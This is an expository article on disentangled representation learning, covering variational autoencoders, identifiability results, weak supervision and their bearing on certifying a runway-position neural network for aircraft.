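# Disentangled representation learning and its bearing on model robustness and verifiability

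## What a disentangled representation is and why it might make a model safer

A disentangled representation is a short numerical description of an input, such as a photograph, in which each number depends on only one property of the scene. Machine-learning researchers have worked on such representations since the early 2010s, and some now hope that a neural network built around one would be easier to trust in an aircraft or a car.

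*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, works through the example of an aircraft on a runway with a single forward-facing camera. A neural network has to estimate from each picture how far the aircraft sits to one side and how far its nose points away from the direction of the runway (the yaw). The thesis sets the operating range at 10 metres either way for the sideways offset and 15 degrees either way for the yaw. The network need not answer correctly outside that range, but it should reject the picture.

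The picture also depends on many other things, such as the time of day, the choice of runway, the weather, the texture of the tarmac, or a vehicle on the grass. These are all latent factors, as are the offset and the yaw, meaning unobserved quantities that help determine an observation. The offset and the yaw are content factors, because the task is to predict them. The rest are style factors, which change the input but should not change the prediction. The division depends on the task. If a network had to predict the time of day from the same pictures, time of day would be a content factor and yaw would be a style factor.

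Valentin treats the picture $x$ as the output of an unknown process, $x = g^*(v^c, v^s)$, where $v^c$ holds the content factors and $v^s$ the style factors. The process is partly random, so the same factors can produce many pictures that differ in pixel noise or in the exact look of the grass. The factors also interact within the picture. Changing the yaw rotates the runway's sidelines by an amount that depends on the offset, and the look of the shadows cast by the sun depends on the tarmac. No pixel depends on yaw alone, so the network has to recover two numbers from the mixture. This only makes sense if each picture has one right answer, which is not the case when, for instance, two parallel runways are in view.

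### Encoder, decoder and the variational autoencoder

An encoder maps an input to a short list of numbers, called the code. A decoder, or generator, maps a code back to an input. In an autoencoder, engineers train the two together on pictures alone, so that the decoder's output matches the encoder's input. The code is a bottleneck, so if a million pixels are reduced to ten numbers, those numbers have to hold whatever matters most for reconstructing the picture.

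Good reconstruction does not guarantee a well-organised code. The encoder can send each picture to a point far from all the others, and the space between the points then decodes to nothing sensible. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls this a "fractured" latent space. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which avoids this by making the code random. For each picture, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every coordinate $j$ of the code. Training then draws the coordinate as $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is standard normal noise. Because the noise comes from outside the network, the training algorithm can still compute how a small change in $\mu_j$ or $\sigma_j$ would alter the result and use this to adjust the encoder.

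Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over all pictures:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the distribution over codes that the encoder outputs for picture $x$, and $p(x|z)$ is the distribution over pictures that the decoder outputs for code $z$. The prior $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution, the same for every picture.

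The reconstruction term, on the left, is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original picture, averaged over random draws of the code. If the decoder's distribution is Gaussian with a fixed spread, this term is the negative squared pixel error, up to scaling and a constant.

The other term subtracts a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this picture departs from the prior. For Gaussians it is a sum over coordinates of $\frac{1}{2}(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2)$. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every picture adds nothing to the divergence, but it also conveys nothing about the picture. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 specifies its value precisely and adds about 3.8. Because the term penalizes means far from 0 and small standard deviations, the codes of different pictures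 crowd around the origin and overlap. The noise often carries one picture's code into its neighbour's region, so nearby codes have to decode to similar pictures.

Ideally, training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the whole model assigns to a real picture, but that requires an integral over all possible codes, which is generally intractable when the decoder is a neural network. Training instead maximises $\mathcal{L}(x)$, which is usually called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds $\log p(x)$. The gap between them is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of codes given the picture. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that raising the bound therefore improves the generative model and the encoder at once. However, neither term in $\mathcal{L}(x)$ refers to offset or yaw, so a VAE can score well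 with a code that mixes the two.

### What counts as disentangled

In a disentangled representation, each coordinate of the code, or each block of coordinates, responds to only one latent factor. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, describe a one-to-one match in which varying one factor while the others stay fixed changes exactly one coordinate (or group of coordinates). Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, formalize this by calling the map $h$ from the true factors $v$ to the code $z$ decomposable if, after some reordering of the factors, it splits into separate functions $z_1 = h_1(v_1)$, $z_2 = h_2(v_2)$ and so on.

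In the runway example, the code (offset/10, yaw/15) is disentangled. A code that lists yaw first, flips a sign, or stores the cube of offset/10 is also disentangled. The cube distorts distances, though. Moving from 0 to 5 metres changes that coordinate by 0.125, while moving from 5 to 10 metres changes it by 0.875. Disentanglement permits this, but the safety argument also needs distances in the code to reflect how much the offset or yaw changes.

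Researchers disagree about whether the definition should require statistical independence. Valentin counts two variables as disentangled only if they are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other, and each stands for a concept that a person can interpret. Matthes and colleagues define factors by how they act on the observation, whatever their distribution. Suppose a crosswind tends to both push the aircraft sideways and turn its nose. Offset and yaw are then correlated, which violates Valentin's independence condition, but they still have distinct effects on the picture, and a code can store them separately.

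A code can compress data well without being disentangled. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method of compression, finds the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary most and drops the others. Suppose we replace the two numbers in the disentangled runway code, $a$ and $b$, with $a+b$ and $a-b$. The new code is just as short and loses no information, so a decoder can redraw the picture from it equally well. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and have equal variance, the new numbers are also uncorrelated, as PCA requires. Yet a change in yaw alone now changes both of them. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, make the general point that a code with independent coordinates need not be disentangled, because its axes need not line up with the factors. Łazęcka (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*,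 raises the same objection to unsupervised methods that aim at independence.

A code can also be linearly decodable without being disentangled. To test this, researchers fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the coordinates that predicts a known factor, and report the share of the factor's variance that the probe explains ($R^2$). The code $(a+b, a-b)$ gets an $R^2$ of 1, since half the sum of its two coordinates is $a$.

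Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found that even a network with random weights can pass a linear probe test. They fed two latent factors through a fixed random transformation and then through an untrained network. Once that network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both factors almost perfectly. But at a width of 1,024 units, the two factors explained about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's features, compared with 99% for a network they had trained to report the factors, with a penalty on large weights.

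Their results for DINOv3, a large vision model pretrained without labels, fall in between. A probe predicted the positions of people and animals in synthetic scenes from the model's features with an average $R^2$ of 0.88, while those positions explained only 18% of the variance in the same features. The low share is not in itself a defect, because a general-purpose model should represent much besides position. But a predictor built on such features can use everything else they contain, and a high probe score does not reveal this.

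### Where the aim came from

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) made an influential case for disentangled representations in *Representation Learning*. They suggested that a learning algorithm's success depends on its representation because some representations entangle and hide the factors behind the data. In an image, for example, light sources, shapes and materials interact, and a shadow can look like the edge of an object. They expected a representation that separated these factors to be significantly more robust to the variety of natural data.

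Bengio and colleagues also distinguished disentangling from invariance. An invariant feature is insensitive to some kind of variation and so discards information about it, whereas a disentangled code keeps that information but represents it separately. They preferred to keep as much information as practical, because designers can seldom tell in advance which variations a later task will need. They left open what training objective would achieve this.

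The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues multiplies the KL term of the VAE objective by a number β greater than 1, which pushes harder towards independent coordinates but can make reconstructions blurrier. Trained without labels on photographs of celebrities, with β set to 250, the model stored the direction of the head separately from other properties. In an ordinary VAE, the coordinate that turned the head also changed the person's expression, glasses and apparent gender. Locatello and colleagues later proved that unlabelled data cannot guarantee such a result without further assumptions, and much of the field moved to weak supervision, which uses partial information about the factors, such as which ones two pictures share.

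### Spurious correlation, distribution shift and formal verification

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not once the system is deployed. Suppose most of the training pictures with the aircraft left of centre come from morning flights, when shadows fall to one side. A network can then lower its training error by using the shadows to predict the aircraft's position. Held-out pictures from the same flights contain the same pattern, so the network also does well on the usual test. Valentin notes that deep networks can often predict well from such artefacts, that the networks' lack of structure makes the problem hard to detect, and that the consequences can be catastrophic if the pattern is absent when the system runs.

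Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. In the mildest case, the input combines familiar features in a new way, such as a known runway in a known kind of fog when the training set never had the two together. A larger shift introduces a style feature that no training image contained, such as a new kind of surface marking. In the extreme case, the input has nothing in common with the training data. Valentin hopes for good predictions on new combinations of familiar features, and wants the system to reject inputs to which it cannot generalise. In the runway example, operating rules limit the content factors, so most of the novelty the network must handle is in style. Changes in style also expose spurious correlations, so a network that relies on shadows makes errors when it is first used in the afternoon.

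Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a stated set, even an infinite one, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Usually the set consists of one picture and every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The condition might be that the estimated offset stays within half a metre of the true value. Many verification tools enclose the set in a simple geometric shape and compute, layer by layer, a region certain to contain every possible output. If the whole region meets the condition, the proof is complete. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the region may include outputs the network can't produce. Valentin objects that sets of small pixel changes describe natural disturbances poorly. A low sun falls outside the set because it changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, while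 the set includes faint patterns of static that no camera would record.

### The safety argument and its four links

Neural networks are difficult to certify. For conventional software, certifiers can examine the possible execution paths and check the program against known principles. A neural network replaces the program's named quantities with unstructured intermediate values, often millions of them, and nobody can identify the one that represents yaw. Valentin concludes that a network for safety-critical use needs internal structure that engineers can reason about.

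The thesis proposes a design with three parts. An encoder produces a code with a content block $z^c$ and a style block $z^s$. A decoder redraws the picture from both blocks. A simple function called the head, preferably linear or nearly so, computes the offset and the yaw from $z^c$ alone. The encoder and decoder train on pairs of pictures labelled with the content factor they share, without numerical values for offset or yaw. The code thus keeps style information, as Bengio and colleagues recommended, but the head does not use it.

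Valentin then sets two conditions. The content block must track the content factors in a meaningful metric, so that the distance between two codes reflects the distance between the two true positions. It must also carry no information about style. If both conditions hold, Valentin argues, the model is "very unlikely" to rely on spurious correlations. Valentin calls this a strong result but doesn't attach a probability to it.

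In the shadow example, the head cannot exploit the shadows if the content block $z^c$ is free of style information, because $z^c$ is its only input and contains no trace of them. The metric condition rules out a different fault, in which the encoder assigns each training position an arbitrary code, as in a lookup table, so the codes have no order that extends to the positions in between.

The same structure lets engineers check the model against known mechanisms. They can change one content coordinate in small steps, decode the results and see whether the runway turns smoothly. They can also use the aircraft's speed to calculate how far its offset could change between two frames, and treat a larger jump in the code as a sign of error.

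The argument has four steps, and each needs its own evidence. For instance, a network could fail less often in bad weather without becoming easier to verify.

1. The factors can be recovered. Some practical combination of data and training has to produce a content block that matches offset and yaw, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. It also has to do so from information that is cheaper to collect than a measured position for every picture.

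2. Recovery can be confirmed. Latent factors are unobserved, so engineers need a test that tells a disentangled code from one like $(a+b, a-b)$ and that notices traces of style in the content block.

3. Recovered factors reduce failures. A predictor that reads only the content block has to make fewer or smaller errors than an ordinary network when the light, the runway or the weather differs from the training data.

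4. Recovered factors make proofs easier. If a decoder can turn a range of offsets, yaws and lighting conditions into the corresponding pictures, a verification tool can take its set of inputs from those ranges instead of from pixel changes. The resulting proof would cover, say, every position within two metres of the centreline between noon and dusk, provided that the decoder's pictures stand in faithfully for what the camera would record.

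## What the data alone can reveal about the underlying factors

A camera can record thousands of runway pictures cheaply, but the true offset and yaw have to come from a separate measurement. It would be convenient if the pictures alone determined the two factors. Whether they do is a question of identifiability. A family of models is identifiable if every model in it that fits the data perfectly recovers the same factors, up to stated harmless changes. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, write the condition as

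$$p_\theta(x) = p_{\tilde\theta}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \tilde\theta \sim \theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the whole model, including its decoder and its distribution over the factors, and $p_\theta(x)$ is the distribution of pictures it produces. $\sim$ means "equal up to the permitted changes", and the set of permitted changes is the equivalence class. The condition assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so if it fails, more pictures will not help.

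### How exactly a result can recover the factors

Most identifiability results use one of three equivalence classes. In the table, $a$ is offset/10 and $b$ is yaw/15.

| Equivalence class | Changes it leaves open | A code it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | Swap coordinates; multiply each by a nonzero constant and shift it | $(-2b,\ 3a+1)$ |
| Elementwise nonlinear | Swap coordinates; pass each through its own invertible function | $(b^3,\ e^a)$ |
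| Affine | Replace the coordinates by any invertible linear mixture, plus a constant | $(a+b,\ a-b)$ |

Recovery up to reordering and rescaling is the strictest of the three and the most useful here, because it keeps the factors separate and preserves the relative spacing of values along each one. Elementwise recovery allows distortions such as cubing a factor, so engineers would need enough measured positions to trace a curve for each coordinate to meet Valentin's metric condition.

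Affine recovery can leave the factors mixed, but a linear head can undo the mixture. With two factors and no noise, three pictures with measured positions are enough to calculate the correction, provided the positions do not lie on one line. The mixture is harmful when it combines content with style. If a coordinate of the content block holds $a$ plus the angle of the sun, and that angle appears nowhere else in the block, the head cannot subtract it.

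### Why unlabelled pictures are not enough

Suppose a decoder draws every picture correctly from the true offset and yaw, and the two factors are independent, each uniformly distributed over its operating range. We can then construct a rival model in four steps.

1. Rescale each factor to run evenly from 0 to 1: $u_1 = (\text{offset}+10)/20$ and $u_2 = (\text{yaw}+15)/30$.
2. Turn each result into a standard normal variable, $s_i = \Phi^{-1}(u_i)$, where $\Phi(s)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $s$.
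3. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees: $t_1 = (s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $t_2 = (s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2}$.
4. Map back to the original ranges: $\text{offset}' = 20\,\Phi(t_1) - 10$ and $\text{yaw}' = 30\,\Phi(t_2) - 15$.

The joint density of two independent standard normal variables depends only on $s_1^2 + s_2^2$, the squared distance from the origin, and a rotation doesn't change that distance. So $t_1$ and $t_2$ are also independent standard normal variables, and offset′ and yaw′ have the same distribution as the true offset and yaw. Because every step is reversible, a new decoder can recover the true values from offset′ and yaw′ and draw the same picture as before, so the two models produce identical distributions of pictures.

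But their codes are very different. An aircraft 5 metres to the right and pointing straight ahead gets an offset′ of 3.7 metres and a yaw′ of 5.5 degrees. If its nose then turns 7.5 degrees to the right, offset′ drops to 0 and yaw′ rises to 9.9 degrees. An engineer who mistook offset′ for the offset would place this aircraft on the centreline. Almost any other angle of rotation also mixes the factors, so there are infinitely many such models.

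Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved the general version for any two or more independent factors that have a density. The proof replaces the 45-degree rotation with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries, so each new coordinate depends on every original factor almost everywhere. A learning method that receives only pictures cannot distinguish the two models, so any code it returns is entangled with respect to at least one of them.

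This difficulty was already known from independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent signals from an unknown mixture of them. If the mixture is linear, ICA can recover the signals as long as at most one is Gaussian. A linear model cannot carry out steps 2 and 4 above, and rotating non-Gaussian signals makes them dependent, so a wrong answer can be detected. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that when the mixture is nonlinear, wrong answers can also consist of independent signals. Locatello and colleagues credit that work with similar results and describe their own contribution as explicitly constructing completely entangled alternatives. Khemakhem and colleagues extend the negative result to any model with one fixed distribution over its factors, so assuming that the factors are correlated does not help.

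These proofs show that unlabelled training cannot guarantee recovery of the underlying factors for arbitrary decoders. It may still recover them in practice if real scenes have enough structure and VAEs have a strong enough built-in preference for disentangled codes.

### A test on 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested that possibility in the same 2019 conference paper. They took six methods that modify the VAE objective, including the β-VAE, and trained each at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven sets of small images with known factors, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models used the same network architecture and a code of ten numbers. The researchers then scored each model against the true factors with six disentanglement metrics.

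No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which sets, for example, the network's starting weights. A poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

Engineers could reduce this problem by training 50 models and keeping the best, but they would have to identify it without labels. Locatello and colleagues tested four quantities that can be computed without labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the evidence lower bound, and an estimate of how strongly the coordinates depend on one another. None had a clear relationship with the disentanglement scores. The theorem gives a reason to expect this, since an entangled model can fit the images exactly as well as a disentangled one.

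They also tried to transfer settings from labelled data. They picked the method and penalty strength that scored best on one data set and metric, then counted how often that choice did at least as well as a randomly selected model under other conditions. It did so in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed, 59.3% on a different data set, and 54.9% when both the data set and the metric changed, which is little better than chance. Even a good setting gives no way to choose among seeds.

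As intended, stronger penalties generally made the coordinates of randomly drawn codes less correlated. But researchers normally use the encoder's mean as the representation, and for most methods the coordinates of the mean became more correlated. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably reduce the number of labels that a later predictor needed. Locatello and colleagues caution that this result might change with models that disentangle more reliably. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of the study, adds that the metrics differ systematically in what they count as disentangled.

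In the runway example, a team with only unlabelled pictures might well train a good encoder but not know which one it was. To do better, the team has to make further assumptions or record more information. Locatello and colleagues later proved that pairs of pictures with some factors in common can be enough. Other methods need neither pairs nor factor labels, but each depends on a substantial assumption.

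### Recording the conditions

One route is to store an auxiliary variable $u$ with each picture, such as the time, the airport or the reported wind. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that the factors are independent once $u$ is fixed, and that their distributions change with $u$ while the decoder stays the same.

A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose that on calm days offset and yaw, in suitable units, are independent standard normal variables. On gusty days the standard deviation of the offset triples, while the yaw's stays at 1. The model that rotates the two factors by 45 degrees still fits the calm pictures. On gusty days, however, its coordinates have a covariance of $(9-1)/2 = 4$ and a correlation of 0.8. The rotated model is therefore ruled out, because it violates the assumption of independence given $u$.

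In the full theorem, the distribution of the factors given $u$ has the form

$$p(z|u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\right]$$

Each of the $n$ factors has $k$ summaries, given by the functions $T_{ij}$, and $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ is the weight on each summary under condition $u$. $Q_i$ is a fixed base density, and $Z_i(u)$ makes the total probability 1. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change with $u$, $k$ is 2 and the summaries are $z_i$ and $z_i^2$. The decoder can be almost any function that maps different codes to different pictures, and the noise it adds must not depend on the factors.

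The data must also contain at least $nk+1$ values of $u$ whose effects differ enough that, with one value as the baseline, the changes in $\lambda$ at the other $nk$ values form an invertible matrix. Two Gaussian factors with changing means and variances need five values of $u$. Style factors count too, so a scene with ten Gaussian factors in total needs 21. Every factor has to respond to $u$, because a factor whose distribution never changes makes the matrix non-invertible. Time of day is therefore a poor choice on its own, since it changes the light but probably doesn't affect how far left or right pilots land.

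If these conditions hold, the theorem recovers the summaries $T_{ij}$ up to an affine transformation. With $k$ of at least 2 and some smoothness, this affine mixing is also removed, and the factors are identifiable up to reordering and elementwise functions. However, if the factors are Gaussian with fixed, equal variances and only their means change, a rotation turns them into another set of independent Gaussians with changing means, so the affine ambiguity remains. Wind that shifts the average offset and yaw without changing their spread would therefore not separate them.

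Khemakhem and colleagues built a VAE on this principle and tested it on simulated signals with five factors and 40 conditions. They paired each learned coordinate with the true factor it matched best, and the average correlation was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a related method all failed to recover the factors. The simulation was designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so it confirms the theory but doesn't show that real images meet those assumptions. In a correction, the researchers withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete observations because of an error in the proof. Digital pixel values are discrete, although researchers commonly treat them as continuous.

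### Restricting the decoder

The rival runway model needs a strange decoder that combines offset′ and yaw′ before generating the image. If assumptions about how factors affect the image rule out such decoders, the ambiguity may disappear. Matthes and colleagues prove several results of this kind that also hold when factors are correlated.

Their simplest condition is that no two factors affect the same pixel. If the learned decoder also meets this condition, and no true factor can be split into parts that affect separate pixels, then the learned coordinates match the true factors up to reordering and invertible changes within each one. The condition holds for images of two objects that never overlap, but not for the runway, where offset and yaw both move the sidelines.

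A looser condition lets two factors affect the same pixels as long as each also affects some pixels that the other does not. It also requires that the learned decoder use no more connections between coordinates and pixels than the true one, and that the effects of different factors not cancel. The runway example may not meet this condition either. Turning the camera (yaw) moves everything in view, including the horizon, while shifting it sideways (offset) hardly moves distant objects, so yaw may affect every pixel that offset affects. Matthes and colleagues also give conditions on how the effect of one factor changes as another varies.

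Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, use a geometric condition instead. Write the decoder as $f$ and list the change in every pixel caused by a tiny increase in factor $z_i$. This list is a vector, $\partial f/\partial z_i$, and together these vectors form the columns of the decoder's Jacobian. The condition is that the columns are orthogonal at every point:

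$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

Orthogonality allows two factors to affect the same pixels, provided the products of their effects on each pixel add up to zero across the picture. This condition alone is not enough to determine the factors, because polar and Cartesian coordinates both satisfy it. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a ball on a field, whose position can be given as $(x, y)$ or as a distance and an angle.

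The factors are identifiable up to reordering and elementwise functions if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian, or if each has a bounded range and every combination of values can occur. For positions on a rectangular field, the second condition favours Cartesian over polar coordinates, because every $x$ can occur with every $y$, but the greatest possible distance from the centre depends on the angle.

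The proof also needs a technical assumption. Take any two models in the family that produce the same pictures, and consider the rotation that carries one model's column directions onto the other's. At any point where this rotation stays constant, to every order, as each factor varies alone, it must also stay constant as the factors vary together. The proof shows that the rotation is constant along the edges of the range of factors, then uses this assumption to extend the result to the interior. Simon and colleagues defend both orthogonality and this assumption as part of what it means to be a separate factor, rather than as properties to check in a given data set.

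That defence fits the runway example poorly. The nearby runway shifts left in the picture both when the aircraft moves right and when its nose turns right. The two lists of pixel changes therefore resemble each other, and their dot product is unlikely to be zero. An orthogonal decoder would have to use other coordinates, perhaps blends of offset and yaw, even though the pilot needs offset and yaw themselves.

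Simon and colleagues tested the theory on 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that compute the probability of their data exactly. They simulated data that met the theory's conditions, with three, six or nine factors that were either independent or dependent. All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but those trained with a penalty for non-orthogonal columns recovered the factors far better, often nearly perfectly. Dependence between factors made little difference.

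A further experiment may explain why VAEs disentangle. An ordinary VAE adds separate noise to each coordinate, which earlier work had shown to favour orthogonal columns. The researchers replaced this noise with a more flexible kind that doesn't. On images of simple 3D shapes, the average of one disentanglement score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.53 to 0.18. The ordinary VAEs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.30 across seeds, so the preference for orthogonal columns helps, but not reliably.

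Simon and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Locatello and colleagues' result, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Locatello and colleagues ruled out success for arbitrary decoders and called for explicit assumptions, and orthogonality is such an assumption. How to enforce orthogonality efficiently on large images remains an open problem.

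### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

A team without labels can still train its network several times and compare the codes. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate what such a comparison can establish from what it cannot. Let $f_\theta$ and $f_{\theta'}$ be the encoders from any two perfectly trained runs, $v(x)$ the true factors behind picture $x$, and $h$ a permitted change such as a rotation. The two properties are:

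$$\text{statistical:}\quad \|f_\theta - h \circ f_{\theta'}\| \le \epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{structural:}\quad \|h \circ f_\theta - v\| \le \epsilon$$

Each condition must hold for some permitted $h$, and the double bars denote the largest error over essentially all pictures. Statistical identifiability means that runs agree with each other to within $\epsilon$, while structural identifiability means that every run agrees with the true factors to within $\epsilon$. If $h$ preserves distances, structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability with a tolerance of $2\epsilon$, because two codes that are each within $\epsilon$ of the true factors are within $2\epsilon$ of each other.

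Runs can agree with each other without recovering the true factors, which matters for safety. Fifty runs might all learn to infer the aircraft's position from the shadows in the morning pictures, so they would agree perfectly but all be wrong in the afternoon. Valentin's argument requires structural identifiability because both of its conditions refer to the true factors. Comparing runs is still useful, since large disagreements beyond the permitted changes show that at least one run is wrong.

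Statistical identifiability is easier to obtain. Nelson and colleagues prove that if runs agree in their final outputs, codes inside the network also agree up to rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

$$\epsilon = c\,\sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta$$

The constants $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. The decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$. The bound tightens slowly as $L$ falls, with the square root at 0.46 for a distortion of 10% and still at 0.14 for 1%. The next step is to apply linear ICA to the code to remove the remaining rotation.

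In practice, the codes of two separately trained copies of an image classifier called ResNet-18 agreed only partially. Matching their coordinates one to one left an average error of 38% of the code's diameter. ICA reduced the error to 31%, and the best rotation, calculated with access to both codes, reduced it to 21%.

To recover the true factors, Nelson and colleagues must also assume that the real process generating the images barely distorts distances, that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. A white square sliding across a black background meets the distance condition because each step changes the same number of pixels. A runway in changing weather fits it less well, because a metre of sideways movement changes the pixels much less in fog than in clear air. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of assumption is hard to test.

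A plain autoencoder followed by ICA nevertheless produced good results. On a measure of how far each coordinate encodes a single factor, it averaged 0.65 over four sets of images, against 0.59 for a β-VAE and 0.39 for the autoencoder alone. On the only set of real photographs, which showed a robot arm, it scored 0.44 and the best rival scored 0.51. Training used no labels, but the researchers used the true factors to choose among the trained models, which a team with only unlabelled runway pictures could not do.

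## Choosing weak labels and what each kind guarantees

A team that cannot rely on assumptions about the decoder has to record something about the factors. Several kinds of weak supervision take less work than measuring the offset and yaw for every picture, and each rules out a different set of wrong codes.

### What a team can record

| Kind | What the team records | A way to get it on a runway |
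|---|---|---|
| Restricted labelling | The values of some factors | Precise satellite positioning, synchronised with the camera |
| Sharing pairs | Two pictures have the same value of a known factor | Return to the same painted line on different days |
| Change pairs | Two pictures differ only in a known factor | Trigger two cameras, mounted side by side, at the same moment |
| Rankings | Which of two pictures has the larger value of a known factor | Ask a person which picture was taken further to the right |
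| Unknown sparse change | Some factors changed and others did not | Take two frames from one video |
| Repeated actions | The same action separates the two pictures in many pairs | Move the camera one metre sideways at every site |

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, analysed the first four kinds. Rankings need a factor with a natural order, so they suit offset and yaw but not the choice of runway. Sharing pairs don't require anyone to measure the shared value, but offset is continuous, so two pictures from unrelated flights almost never have exactly the same offset. The team has to stage the pairs, accept approximate matches, or render the pairs in a simulator, where exact sharing is easy but the pictures are synthetic.

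Comparisons are especially useful when a factor has no agreed scale. Chen and Batmanghelich (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, studied lung scans of people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, whose severity doctors usually judge from two or three breathing measurements. They labelled pairs of people by how similar these measurements were, which avoided combining the measurements into one number. They also tested the method on five standard image datasets, with labels for 0.01% of all pairs. For 60,000 images, that is still about 180,000 labelled pairs, or three per image. Their method beat the next-best one by more than 40% on a common disentanglement score, though most of the other methods used no labels.

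Software can also make pairs by altering a picture (data augmentation). Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* that learning from such pairs can recover the content factors as a block, up to an invertible function. The result holds even if style depends on content, but the alterations must never change content and must sometimes change each style factor.

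Alterations that meet the first condition are hard to find. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained encoders on altered pairs of rendered scenes with known factors, then predicted the object's position from the code. The $R^2$ was 0.61 with colour distortion and 0.00 with tight cropping. Cropping a runway picture moves the sidelines within the frame, so it would alter the apparent offset and yaw. Recolouring is safer, but it imitates only a few of the ways weather and light change a scene.

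### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu and colleagues split disentanglement into two properties. Let $I$ be a set of factors, such as the offset alone, and let $\bar I$ be all the others. The code has a block $z_I$ for the factors in $I$ and a block $z_{\bar I}$ for the rest. Let $g$ be the learned generator and $e^*$ a hypothetical function that returns the true factors of any picture.

Consistency means that a code coordinate and its factor stay matched when everything else varies. Draw $z_I$ once, draw the rest of the code twice given that value, and generate both pictures. The block is consistent if the instrument always reads the same value of factor $I$ from both:

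$$C(I):\quad \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,e^*_I(g(z_I, z_{\bar I})) - e^*_I(g(z_I, z'_{\bar I}))\,\big\|^2 = 0$$

Restrictiveness means that changing a code coordinate changes its own factor and no other. Here the remainder stays fixed, $z_I$ varies, and the instrument reads the other factors:

$$R(I):\quad \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,e^*_{\bar I}(g(z_I, z_{\bar I})) - e^*_{\bar I}(g(z'_I, z_{\bar I}))\,\big\|^2 = 0$$

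A block disentangles its factors, written $D(I)$, if it is both consistent and restrictive. Neither property implies the other, and Shu and colleagues found trained models with only one of them. In one model, a coordinate was consistent because each of its values always produced the same object colour, but it was not restrictive because changing it also changed other factors, such as the type of object. In another, a coordinate was restrictive because changing it altered only the colour, but it was not consistent because the colour that a given value produced depended on the rest of the code.

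These definitions test the generator, and a parallel pair tests the encoder by varying the true factors and observing how the code changes. The encoder is consistent for offset if its offset code stays the same whenever the true offset does, even if the yaw and light change. Neither pair requires the factors to be independent, because the sampling preserves any correlations between them.

The two properties obey a small set of rules, which hold for both versions.

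| Rule | Statement |
|---|---|
| Complement | $C(I)$ holds exactly when $R(\bar I)$ does |
| Union | $C(I)$ and $C(J)$ imply $C(I \cup J)$; the same for $R$ |
| Intersection | $C(I)$ and $C(J)$ imply $C(I \cap J)$; the same for $R$ |
| Full disentanglement | If every single factor has $C$, every factor is disentangled; the same for $R$ |

The complement rule restates the definitions, because "the offset does not change when the rest of the code changes" and "changing the rest of the code does not change the offset" are the same condition. The last rule follows from the others. If every factor is consistent, the union of all of them except yaw is consistent, so yaw is restrictive by the complement rule. Yaw is also consistent by assumption, so it is disentangled. The same argument works for each factor.

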